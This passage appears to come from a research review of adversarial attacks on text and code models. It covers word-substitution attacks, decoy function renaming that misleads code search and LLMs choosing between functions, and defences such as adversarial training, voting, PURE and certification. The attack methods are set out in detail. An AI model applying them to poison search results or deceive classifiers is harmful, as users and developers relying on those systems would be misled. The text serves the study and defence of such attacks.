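Here $e$ is a token's embedding, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the similarity between function and query at the $i$-th occurrence of $t$ in that name. The first part estimates how much the swap would raise the similarity. The second favours tokens that resemble a word $q$ in the query. The new name must have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, so that it still looks like one a programmer might choose. The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the best version.

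In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data", and the function writes a table to a file. The attack renamed the function from "write_fits" to "load_fast" and changed its variables. The function's similarity to the query rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+ and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times as large.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on search using mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the correct function ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and MRR is the average score, here multiplied by 100. For each query, they turned 10% of the irrelevant functions into decoys. MRR fell from 87.1 to 9.5 for Voyage-code-3, a commercial model, and from 83.0 to 6.0 for Nomic-embed-code.

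This result depends on having many decoys for the same query. In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 functions, with one decoy per query. MRR fell from 79.0 to 40.8 for CodeT5+, but only from 81.2 to 66.8 for Nomic-embed-code and from 78.9 to 67.0 for OASIS, another larger model. If a decoy pushes a correct result from first place to second, that query's score falls from 1 to 0.5. The losses therefore correspond to about 15 successful decoys out of 20 on CodeT5+ and five or six on each of the others. The correct function almost always stayed in the top five.

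The decoys also misled general-purpose models that read the code. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro a detailed description and a set of functions to choose from, including two decoys made using CodeT5+. Averaged over five programming languages, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the decoys were made without the rule about underscores and capitals, accuracy fell only to 90.4% and 91.4%, although the decoys misled the embedding models just as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that incoherent names are less likely to mislead large language models.

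The newest general-purpose models in these studies are GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all the tests on them involve code. None of the studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. Apart from Lan and colleagues' work on Jev, the text results above include no models newer than 2024.

### Whether larger models resist better

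Liu and colleagues' results for variable renaming show no steady relation between size and robustness. The last two columns give the share of previously solved problems that each model lost, averaged over three ways of choosing the new names:

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval problems solved before | Lost on HumanEval | Lost on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 67% | 2% | under 1% |
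| CodeLlama-7B | 7 billion | 19% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 25% | 24% | 21% |
| CodeGen, one programming language | 2 billion | 41% | 4% | 11% |
| CodeGen, several languages | 2 billion | 30% | 18% | 19% |
| InCoder | 1 billion | 19% | 24% | 27% |

The two models that initially solved the most problems also lost the smallest share of them, and one of these models has only 2 billion parameters. The two CodeGen models are the same size, but the specialised one lost much less. CodeLlama's figures are doubtful, because changing the tabs and spaces in its input raised its HumanEval score from 19% to 56%. Its low starting score may be due to a formatting problem in the test.

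In tests by Dubrovsky and colleagues on MMLU questions, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was at most slightly more resistant to BAE than the 3-billion-parameter one. Both lost 17 points when BAE targeted them directly, so the attack succeeded on 25% of the questions the larger model had answered correctly and 29% for the smaller one. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive, because the changes that lowered the largest model's score by 17 points lowered the scores of the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter models by only 8 and 3. But BAE had searched for changes that fooled the largest model, so the smaller drops don't show that the other two are less sensitive.

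The authorship task gives the clearest case of a larger model doing worse. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven code models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters to identify who wrote a piece of code. They then disguised the author's style, for example by removing comments, adding print statements or changing the control flow. These changes fooled an older neural network 42.2% of the time. Six of the seven models resisted them better than that network, but Code Llama, the largest, did not. It was also the only model the researchers could not fully fine-tune, so its size may not be the reason.

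Dipongkor and colleagues give more weight to which kinds of code token each model relied on. The models with 125 million parameters used many kinds about equally, while the larger ones relied mostly on a few, such as identifiers for UniXcoder and keywords for Code Llama. Each method of hiding who wrote the code changes only some kinds of token, so a model that uses many kinds still has other evidence of the author.

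## Training models to resist the attacks

Size alone does not reliably protect a model, but training might, and how well it works suggests why the model is vulnerable. If a little extra training on altered inputs makes the attacks fail, the model mainly lacked suitable examples, but if the attacks still work after a lot of extra training, the problem is in how the model represents text or code. The evidence falls between these two cases. The most favourable results often come from tests that reused inputs altered before the retraining instead of attacking the retrained model.

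### Retraining on an attack's own examples

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their original correct labels. TextFooler's developers attacked BERT on its training texts, added the versions that fooled it, trained BERT again and then attacked the new model. BERT-Attack's developers ran a similar test. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary BERT and the second for the retrained one:

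| Attack | Task | After-attack accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR film reviews | 11.5% / 18.7% | 16.7% / 21.0% |
| TextFooler | SNLI entailment | 4.0% / 8.3% | 18.5% / 20.1% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI entailment | 7.9% / 23.1% | 8.8% / 10.5% |

The attacks had to change more words, but most of them still succeeded. On MultiNLI, BERT's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 85%, and the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 73%.

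Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered IMDB reviews to the training set and trained their sentiment model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. They attribute this to the variety of changes their genetic attack can make.

Other attack papers report much larger gains. Retraining an LSTM on 2,000 altered texts cut TextBugger's success rate on IMDB from 86.7% to 11.6%. ALERT reports that retraining CodeBERT with up to one altered version of each training program raised its accuracy on programs that had fooled it from zero to about 88%. However, those programs were made to fool the old model. TextBugger's figure also appears to count errors on existing altered texts rather than the results of a new attack on the retrained model.

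Reusing old examples is a much easier test, because a text that fools one model often doesn't fool another. When TextFooler altered IMDB reviews to fool a CNN, a BERT model with no adversarial training still classified 90.2% of them correctly. A retrained model may therefore do well on old examples partly because it is a different model. Comparing it with a copy retrained on ordinary data would show how much the altered examples helped.

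### Why making the examples is slow

Each adversarial example requires its own search. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the full AG News training set and obtained 103,026 successful examples. TextFooler averaged 357 queries to the model per article in its original tests. At that rate, the successful examples alone would have required about 37 million queries.

The examples also go out of date as training changes the model. A more thorough method creates new ones throughout training, which takes even longer. Hauser and colleagues tried both methods, using a faster attack for the second, and compared them with their own approach of substituting words at random. They then attacked each model with TextFooler:

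| Training | Time, AG News / Yelp | Attack success rate, AG News | Attack success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19 min / 32 min | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| TextFooler examples, made once | 45 h / 57 h | 56.2% | 95.1% |
| New examples throughout training | 160 h / 108 h | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| Random substitutions | 5.5 h / 9 h | 52.4% | 29.8% |

Training BERT on adversarial examples from Yelp made it slightly easier to fool, despite 57 hours of work. Hauser and colleagues suggest that these examples were too mild to teach the model much, since 26% of them changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Random substitution required the least computation and was the best defence on Yelp, although Hauser and colleagues stopped the 108-hour run while it was still improving.

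### Random substitutions and a vote

Random substitution works without a search. For each batch of training texts, the program uses the gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most, leaving out stop words. It replaces each with a random word from the counter-fitted embeddings whose cosine similarity is above a threshold $t$, and trains on both versions. The probability of choosing candidate $v_i$ for word $w$ is:

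$$p(v_i) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v_i)}{\sum_j \big(1 - \cos(w, v_j)\big)}$$

If three candidate words have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their probabilities are 11%, 33% and 56%. The formula gives less similar words higher probabilities because the attacks also favour them.

The second step takes place when the model classifies a text. The program makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each at random (again skipping stop words), and adds up the model's raw scores for each label. It then chooses the label with the highest total.

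Hauser and colleagues tested this defence against TextFooler and against versions of PWWS and BERT-Attack that they had tightened to require TextFooler's minimum word similarity. On AG News, that requirement had already prevented most of the two attacks' successes, so their success rates were much lower even without the defence. Hauser and colleagues did not test the defence against BAE, which succeeded on under 1% of texts with the same requirement.

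| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Random substitutions in training | With the vote as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| AG News | PWWS, tightened | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack, tightened | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| Yelp | PWWS, tightened | 33.3% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack, tightened | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

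The attacks' success rates all ended below 5%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on each dataset. These results required both the special training and the vote. With the vote alone, TextFooler succeeded on 10.3% of AG News articles, and ordinary accuracy fell from 94.6% to 87.9%.

The training results suggest that part of the weakness came from a gap in the training data, especially on Yelp, where training with random substitutions prevented two-thirds of TextFooler's successes. The vote's results suggest that the attacks find rare failures. If random changes to an adversarial text usually restore the correct answer, the model can classify most similar texts correctly, and the attacker has found an exception.

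Hauser and colleagues always set the defence's similarity threshold to the same value as the attack's, which gave the defence an unusual advantage. A real defender wouldn't know the attack's threshold, and an attacker could choose less similar substitutes than the model had seen in training.

This kind of training may also teach the model to ignore real changes in meaning, because it treats every substitute as harmless. People in Hauser and colleagues' own study rejected most of TextFooler's substitutes. A model that learns to treat "hardly memorable" and "just memorable" as equivalent is harder to attack but misses a real difference in meaning. Ordinary test accuracy might not reveal this, since few test texts depend on such distinctions.

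### An attacker who knows about the vote

Hauser and colleagues attacked the model without the vote, then used the vote to try to correct the finished texts. They acknowledge that in practice a black-box attacker would receive the result of the vote. They expect the attack to remain difficult in that case, since random answers make it harder to find the right words to replace, but they did not test this. The success rates below 5% therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the vote.

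Results for SAFER, a similar defence, give some reason to doubt Hauser and colleagues' defence. SAFER also replaces words with synonyms and combines the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues tested TextFooler on several BERT models in 2025, BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences (SST2) was 7.6% with SAFER and 6.3% without it. The two defences differ in their training and in how they choose synonyms, so this doesn't show that Hauser and colleagues' defence would fail too.

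### Training on shifted embeddings

A defender can avoid the search for words by altering the embeddings instead. During training, methods such as PGD and FreeLB shift the word embeddings slightly in a direction that increases the model's error, and teach the model to give the correct answer anyway. The shifted embeddings don't need to correspond to real words, because they are used only for training.

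Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, compared these methods with one of their own. They added a layer between BERT and the classifier that compresses BERT's output into 100 or 200 numbers, and trained the model to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \cdot D_{KL}\big[P(T \mid X)\,\|\,Q(T)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second measures how much the distribution of compressed features $T$ for a given text $X$ differs from a reference distribution $Q$ shared by all texts. A feature that reveals much about the text raises the second term, so the model should keep it only if it helps with classification. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1. Zhang and colleagues hoped that training this way would discard the features that attackers can easily manipulate.

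These are the accuracies under TextFooler, which could change at most 15% of the words:

| Defence | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 27.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| FreeLB | 29.5% | 13.6% | 38.3% |
| Compression layer | 37.6% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| Compression layer and FreeLB | 40.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% |

Accuracy on unattacked text barely changed. PGD raised accuracy under attack by 50 points on AG News but by less than three on the short sentences of SST-2, so a defence that works well on one dataset may do little on another. The models still failed on many texts, even though the attacks could change only a limited number of words. The IMDB column comes from only 200 reviews.

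### Removing the dominant direction

PURE, the 2025 defence by Wang and colleagues, changes the vector that the model's last layer produces for each token, without using adversarial examples or shifted embeddings. These vectors tend to share a dominant direction, which accounts for more of their size than any other. Wang and colleagues suspect that attackers exploit this imbalance, and that spreading the vectors more evenly would leave fewer weaknesses.

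If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the token vectors and the unit vector $v_1$ is their dominant direction, or first principal component, PURE subtracts the part of each vector that lies in that direction:

$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\,v_1^{\top}$$

If a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The vectors were similar before and now point in opposite directions. PURE calculates the dominant direction separately for each text, during both fine-tuning and use. After removing it, PURE combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. The method adds no parameters to the model.

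These are BERT's accuracies without PURE and with it:

| Task | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST2) | 92.1% / 90.9% | 6.3% / 30.4% | 30.4% / 47.2% | 13.8% / 36.0% |
| Customer reviews | 92.3% / 88.8% | 4.0% / 37.2% | 36.7% / 58.0% | 10.6% / 33.5% |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 97.4% / 96.8% | 25.3% / 67.9% | 63.2% / 80.1% | 42.0% / 73.8% |
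| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 84.4% / 82.2% | 2.3% / 17.2% | 3.3% / 16.3% | 4.4% / 18.6% |

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training on SST2, with up to four altered versions of each training sentence. The benefit levelled off as they added more versions, and none of these models matched PURE. Averaged over the three attacks, BERT lost 82% of its accuracy without a defence and 58% with PURE.

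Changing the representation helped more than adding examples, which is evidence that the weakness is not only a gap in the data. This does not prove Wang and colleagues' explanation, however, and TextFooler still fooled the protected model on two-thirds of the SST2 sentences that the model had classified correctly.

PURE helped the generative model Qwen2.5 much less. The model's accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler and stayed at 16.9% under PWWS. Removing three directions instead of one raised these figures to 13.2% and 21.9%. Removing five added little more and lowered accuracy without an attack from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that in generative models an attack affects several directions at once, so removing one is not enough.

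### Certified robustness

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. A certificate is a proof that none exists within stated limits. For a program $x$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly as $c$, a certificate with radius $r$ states:

$$f(x') = c \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that differs from } x \text{ in at most } r \text{ identifiers}$$

A certificate for text works the same way, with permitted word substitutions instead of new identifiers. Early methods calculated the range of values that each part of a network could produce under all permitted substitutions. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these methods did not scale to large models and datasets.

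*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnBecome, a defense that needs no training or access to the model's parameters. It makes 100 copies of a program, edits random letters in about 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and takes the model's majority answer across the copies.

The certificate relies on the fact that an attacker's new names can't affect a copy that hides them. Suppose a program has $h$ identifiers and each copy leaves $k$ of them readable. If the attacker renames $r$, the chance that a copy shows at least one of the new names is:

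$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

EnBecome uses the 100 answers to estimate a lower limit $\underline{p}$ and an upper limit $\overline{p}$ for the share of copies that the model classifies correctly. It certifies the largest $r$ for which $\underline{p} - \beta\,\overline{p}$ stays above 0.5, so the correct answer should keep its majority. The stated confidence is 99.9% because the limits are estimates.

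Suppose a program has ten identifiers, each copy leaves one readable, and the limits are 0.92 and 0.99. Renaming four gives a $\beta$ of 0.4, and $0.92 - 0.4 \times 0.99$ is 0.52. Renaming five lowers the result to 0.43, so the certified radius is four.

In the March 2026 tests on CodeBERT, the average certified radius was 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection. Even if these certificates are correct, they offer little protection against attacks like ALERT, which may rename every local variable.

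There is also a gap between the proof and the method. The proof assumes that a copy hides the edited names completely, but EnBecome only changes some of their letters. If an attacker renames "buffer" to "queue", the edited copies might contain "bufxer" and "quxeue", which the model can still tell apart. The proof therefore doesn't cover EnBecome as Han and colleagues built it, and the reported radii are not yet real guarantees. (The proof also treats two events as independent without showing that they are: the model's answer being correct, and a new name being readable.)

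The vote still works well as an ordinary defence. Averaged over MHM, ALERT and CODA, it reduced the attack success rate from 42.4% to 9.7% on defect detection and from 21.5% to 1.3% on clone detection, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. RoPGen, a defence that retrains the model, left the rate on defect detection at 21.8% after about 39 hours of preparation. EnBecome is slower in use, taking 0.7 to 1.5 seconds per program instead of about 0.01. Han and colleagues appear to have measured attack success on altered programs prepared in advance, so these results may not hold against an attacker who can query the vote.

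### Whether protection carries over between attacks on code

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect. In September 2026, Duan and colleagues tested whether retraining code models on one attack protects them against others, including their own, Strike, which changes a program's structure as well as its identifiers.

They split each task's test set in two and attacked the first half to create extra training examples. When an attack failed, they used the version that had come closest to succeeding. After retraining CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, they tested them on successful attacks from the second half. These are the average scores on Strike's altered programs:

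| Task | Attack used for retraining | Score on Strike's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | Strike | 68.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | CODA | 55.4% |
| Vulnerability detection | ALERT | 50.8% |
| Clone detection | ITGen | 77.7% |
| Clone detection | BeamAttack | 75.1% |
| Code summarization | BeamAttack | 10.5 BLEU |
| Code summarization | ALERT | 10.4 BLEU |

Before retraining, the models would score zero on all of these, because Duan and colleagues kept only the programs that had fooled those models. Random guessing would score about 50% on vulnerability detection, so ALERT's 50.8% is not evidence of any protection against Strike. The models retrained on Strike's examples did clearly better than chance. The clone detection scores are also well above chance but far below the models' ordinary accuracy of about 97%.

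On code summarization, protection carried over well between the two attacks that only rename identifiers. Models retrained on ALERT's examples scored 13.7 on BeamAttack's programs, slightly more than the 13.0 of models retrained on BeamAttack's own. Likewise, models retrained on BeamAttack's examples scored 13.6 on ALERT's programs, compared with 12.9 for those retrained on ALERT's. Both groups did worse on Strike's programs, at about 10.5, perhaps because training on renamed identifiers does little to prepare a model for changes to a program's structure. The models retrained on BeamAttack's examples scored 19.7 on unaltered programs, so even the best of these scores was only about two-thirds of ordinary performance.

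Duan and colleagues did not attack the retrained models again. They describe the results as performance on fixed sets of altered programs. An attacker who ran a new search against these models could do considerably better.

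## What the attacks have in common and why a few words are enough

The main attacks on text and code work in roughly the same way. They hide one word or token at a time to find out which ones the model depends on, then replace those with the candidates that hurt the model's predictions most. The attacks differ mainly in where they get candidates and which ones they reject.

| Attack | How it ranks words or tokens | Source of substitutes | What it checks | Original targets |
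|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | sentences by confidence, then words by deletion | letter edits; 5 GloVe neighbours | sentence similarity | a linear model, a CNN, an LSTM and ten outside classifiers |
| PWWS | hides each word and weights the result by its best synonym's effect | WordNet; common named entities | nothing | CNNs and LSTMs |
| TextFooler | deletion | 50 counter-fitted neighbours | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | CNN, LSTM, InferSent, ESIM, BERT |
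| BERT-Attack | masking | 48 predictions from BERT | antonyms (sentiment only); loose sentence similarity | BERT, LSTM, ESIM |
| CodeAttack | masking | 50 predictions from CodeBERT | class of token, share of tokens changed, input similarity | CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, RoBERTa |
| ALERT | hides each occurrence of a variable and adds up the effects | CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT | similarity to the old name; the language's naming rules | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT |

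Only two steps, ranking and trying candidates, use the target model's output, so they are an attack's only source of information about that model's weak points. Several studies have removed one or both steps to see how much they contribute.

### Random words and random substitutes

Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler with the words chosen at random, and Li, Ma and colleagues did the same with BERT-Attack. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, went a step further in their attacks on a fine-tuned RoBERTa. One of their baselines picks words at random but still uses the most damaging WordNet synonym for each, and another picks both at random. These are the models' accuracies:

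| Attack, model and dataset | Before | Full attack | Random words, best substitutes | Random words, random substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | not tested |
| TextFooler, BERT, AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | not tested |
| TextFooler, BERT, SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | not tested |
| BERT-Attack, BERT, MultiNLI | 85.1% | 7.9% | 20.2% | not tested |
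| PWWS, RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.4% | 41.0% | 41.5% | 87.3% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.9% | 57.4% | 68.9% | 87.2% |

The ranking matters greatly for TextFooler but hardly at all for PWWS on IMDB, probably because the random versions differed in how many words they could change. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words fixed, which on MR means three or four words per sentence. The random version of BERT-Attack could make up for bad choices by changing more words, 12.2% instead of 8.8%. When BERT-Attack started with the least important words, it changed 15.0% and still lowered accuracy to 27.2%, a success rate of 68%. The random-word attack on RoBERTa could change up to a fifth of each text, or about 43 words in an average IMDB review, which is enough to hit many of the important ones by chance.

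So the ranking mostly determines how many changes an attack needs. With enough changes, an attacker can often succeed through words the model hardly depends on. This probably also explains why Yoo and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues for code, found that a random order made attacks only slightly worse, since their searches could continue through the rest of the input.

Random substitutes weaken an attack much more. RoBERTa lost only six to eight points when the attack picked both the words and their synonyms at random. In Li, Ji and colleagues' tests, a baseline that altered a random 10% of the words succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7% of texts, depending on the model and dataset, while TextBugger succeeded on 80% to 95% and usually changed fewer words.

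The random tests measure average behaviour, meaning how often a model fails after an arbitrary change. The attacks measure the worst case, or at least the worst version that the search can find. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, because an attacker needs only one failure per text. If a share $p$ of the altered versions of a text fool the model, and an attacker tries $n$ of them independently, then:

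$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 166, the average number of queries TextFooler makes for an MR sentence, the attacker succeeds 81% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the altered versions of a real sentence are not independent and TextFooler's search is guided. But a model that correctly classifies 99 of every 100 altered versions could still have a very low after-attack accuracy.

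### Whether one model's examples fool another

If the attacks exploited something that all models learn from the same data, an example made for one model should fool the others too. Both the TextFooler and the BERT-Attack papers tested this. By definition, the model that an example was made to fool gets it wrong. The last column shows how often other models got it right:

| Attack and dataset | Made to fool | Accuracy of the other models |
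|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB | CNN | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | LSTM | CNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | BERT | CNN 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | LSTM | BERT 83%, larger BERT 87% |
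| BERT-Attack, IMDB | BERT | LSTM 78%, larger BERT 86% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | larger BERT | LSTM 75%, BERT 71% |
| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI | ESIM | BERT 60%, larger BERT 59% |
| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI | BERT | ESIM 59%, larger BERT 43% |
| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI | larger BERT | ESIM 60%, BERT 45% |

On IMDB, most of the adversarial examples fooled only the model they were made for. BERT did about as well on the reviews that had fooled the CNN (90.2%) as on ordinary ones (90.9%). All these models learned from the same reviews, so a flaw in the reviews would have affected more than one model. The attacks seem mainly to have found quirks of individual models, such as an odd response to one word in one context.

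Low transfer, however, understates how much the models have in common. An attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples tend to lie just past the attacked model's decision boundary. A second model with the same weakness, but slightly more confidence in the right answer, would still classify them correctly.

The higher transfer on SNLI and MultiNLI may not be a sign of shared weakness either, because the attacks sometimes change the correct answer on these tasks. When they do, a good model should change its answer too.

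(Jin and colleagues say that examples made for BERT transfer better because BERT is the more accurate model. Their own figures support this in only one of the four possible comparisons, the one in which ESIM is the model tested.)

A larger study, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), tested 63 models on adversarial examples made for one another and found that the models share some weaknesses but not others. On AG News, examples made for LSTMs with the PWWS attack fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time, CNNs 35.3% and models of the BERT family 19.0%. Examples made for the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time and other models in that family 39.6%.

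To see what limits transfer, Yuan and colleagues changed one property of a model at a time and compared the resulting transfer with that between two copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. Under PWWS on AG News, changing how the model splits text into tokens lowered transfer by 28.6 points. Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7, the word embeddings by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same with the genetic attack and on film reviews, though every drop with the genetic attack was under five points.

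They then attacked small groups of models at once, which produced examples that transferred much better to other models, and turned the results into general rules for replacing words. Some of the texts altered by these rules fooled all 63 models. In one, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush" and "keep" became "preserve". In another, "Nortel Networks" became "Nortel Web" and "executives" became "administrators". The models had probably all learned from the same news articles that "Chairman" goes with business and "Web" with technology. Quirks of single models would not easily explain why the same texts fooled all of them.

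### Reliance on a few cues

Yuan and colleagues' examples fit the common explanation that these attacks work because models rely on shortcuts. These are features that usually accompany the right answer in the training data but are not the reason for it. BERT-Attack had to change only 4.4% of the words in an IMDB review, and Li, Ma and colleagues similarly conclude that the model judges a long text by a few words, which people do not naturally do.

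The ranking tests alone don't establish this. In the six-word review from the first section, "superb" has by far the highest importance score, as it should, because it is the best evidence of the reviewer's opinion. A person might also guess that opinion wrong if the word were changed. To reveal a shortcut, an attack has to leave the real evidence in place and change only something that shouldn't matter.

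Names in code come closest to that. In Shen and colleagues' tests, false names often caused models to misinterpret functions that they had interpreted correctly with neutral names, so the names outweighed the code itself.

If attacks succeed because models rely on cues, models that rely on fewer cues should be easier to fool. TextBugger's results are consistent with this, since the linear model was the simplest of Li, Ji and colleagues' own three models and the easiest to fool. The white-box attack had a 95.2% success rate against it on IMDB reviews, compared with 90.5% against the CNN and 86.7% against the LSTM, and the order was the same on MR. Yuan and colleagues report that BERT-family models spread their attention over more words of a text than other models do, and suggest that this is why changing a few words affects them less. Dipongkor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about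 code models that draw on many kinds of token.

### Substitutes that are rare in the training data

The attacks also strongly tend to replace common words with rare ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". Mozes and colleagues found that the words PWWS replaced in IMDB reviews occurred about 1,000 times in the models' training data (geometric mean), while their substitutes occurred about 80 times. People who write such attacks by hand also choose rarer words, according to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022).

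Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the count to sequences of words. For word pairs, for example, a text's score is the average number of times each of its pairs occurs in the training set.

They ran six attacks on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. The altered text had a lower average word frequency than the original in 91% of cases, and a lower average word-pair frequency in 94%. Some substitutions lower the pair frequency but not the word frequency. When an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "will be impressed by", the new word was more common (22 occurrences against 6), but neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurred in the training set.

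Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because random synonyms are rarer still but do less damage. In Mozes and colleagues' random baseline, the replaced words had a typical frequency of about 2,000 and their substitutes about 30, a bigger drop than with PWWS. Yet RoBERTa's accuracy was 87.3% under that baseline and 41.0% under PWWS. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so almost any synonym attack will lower the typical word frequency.

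Rare words seem to make attacks easier. Lu and colleagues made random substitutions in IMDB reviews and found that a CNN was less confident in the correct label when the substitutes were rarer than the original words. When the substitutes were more common, the CNN did about as well as on the original text. Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the original words, which made the attacks much weaker. That rule also left the attacks with fewer candidates, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

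The best evidence that unfamiliar word combinations make models vulnerable comes from training experiments. Lu and colleagues adapted a form of adversarial training that uses the gradient to find the most harmful mixture of synonyms for each word. Their version doesn't use the gradient and instead favours synonyms that form the rarest word pairs. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 36.2% with ordinary training, 65.0% with the gradient-based method and 67.5% with the frequency-based one. Across all three models and three attacks, the average accuracies of the two adversarial methods were within about a percentage point of each other on both datasets. If training on rare combinations protects a model as well as training on the most harmful ones, unfamiliarity must account for a good part of the weakness.

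A defender can also use word rarity without retraining the model. Mozes and colleagues' method replaces each rare word with a more common one of similar meaning before the model classifies the text. In one case, PWWS had turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa rated 56.3% negative. The method restored "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa again rated the sentence 99.9% positive. Across all the IMDB reviews, the method raised accuracy under PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.2 points.

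Rarity is hard to separate from a change of meaning. In the same example, "impertinent" and "odoriferous" are rare, but they are also synonyms for the wrong senses of "smart" and "sweet", and neither is a compliment.

A more general version of the idea is that adversarial texts fall outside the range of normal language. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use it to detect attacks in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*. They mask words in a text and let a masked language model fill the gaps, which should bring an altered text back towards normal language but barely affect an ordinary one. Their detector reached accuracies of up to 98.4% on AG News and 90.1% on SST-2. These results show that successful attacks leave detectably unusual wording, but not that such wording is enough to fool a model, and the random baseline suggests that it usually isn't.

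### Unfamiliar pieces of words

BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a rare substitute might cause trouble because the pieces mean little on their own. This explains misspellings well, but whole words less well.

BERT-Attack gives fairly direct evidence that an attack can succeed without BERT splitting words into several tokens. For an ordinary word, it takes its substitutes straight from BERT's vocabulary, so each one is a single token that appeared in BERT's pre-training. The attack was also only slightly weaker when it skipped every word that BERT splits. The CNNs and LSTMs that TextFooler attacked take whole words as input, and they were easier to fool than BERT.

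The way a model splits text affects which examples fool it, as Yuan and colleagues' transfer results show. PWWS examples made for word-based models with randomly initialised embeddings fooled other such models 45.7% of the time, but fooled models that read single characters only 21.4% of the time. Examples made for the character-based models fooled one another 38.6% of the time, so these models also have weaknesses, but different ones.

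### Whether pre-training helps

TextFooler's results allow a comparison between BERT and older networks. The models did not start from the same accuracy, so the success rate, calculated here from Jin and colleagues' figures, is a fairer measure than after-attack accuracy:

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.4% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| IMDB | 100% | 99.7% | 85.0% |
| Yelp | 98.8% | 97.8% | 93.2% |
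| AG News | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.7% |
| Fake News | 83.6% | 82.6% | 80.3% |

BERT resisted the attack somewhat better on every classification dataset but had almost no advantage on entailment. On SNLI, the attack's success rate was 95.5% against BERT, 95.8% against InferSent and 94.1% against ESIM.

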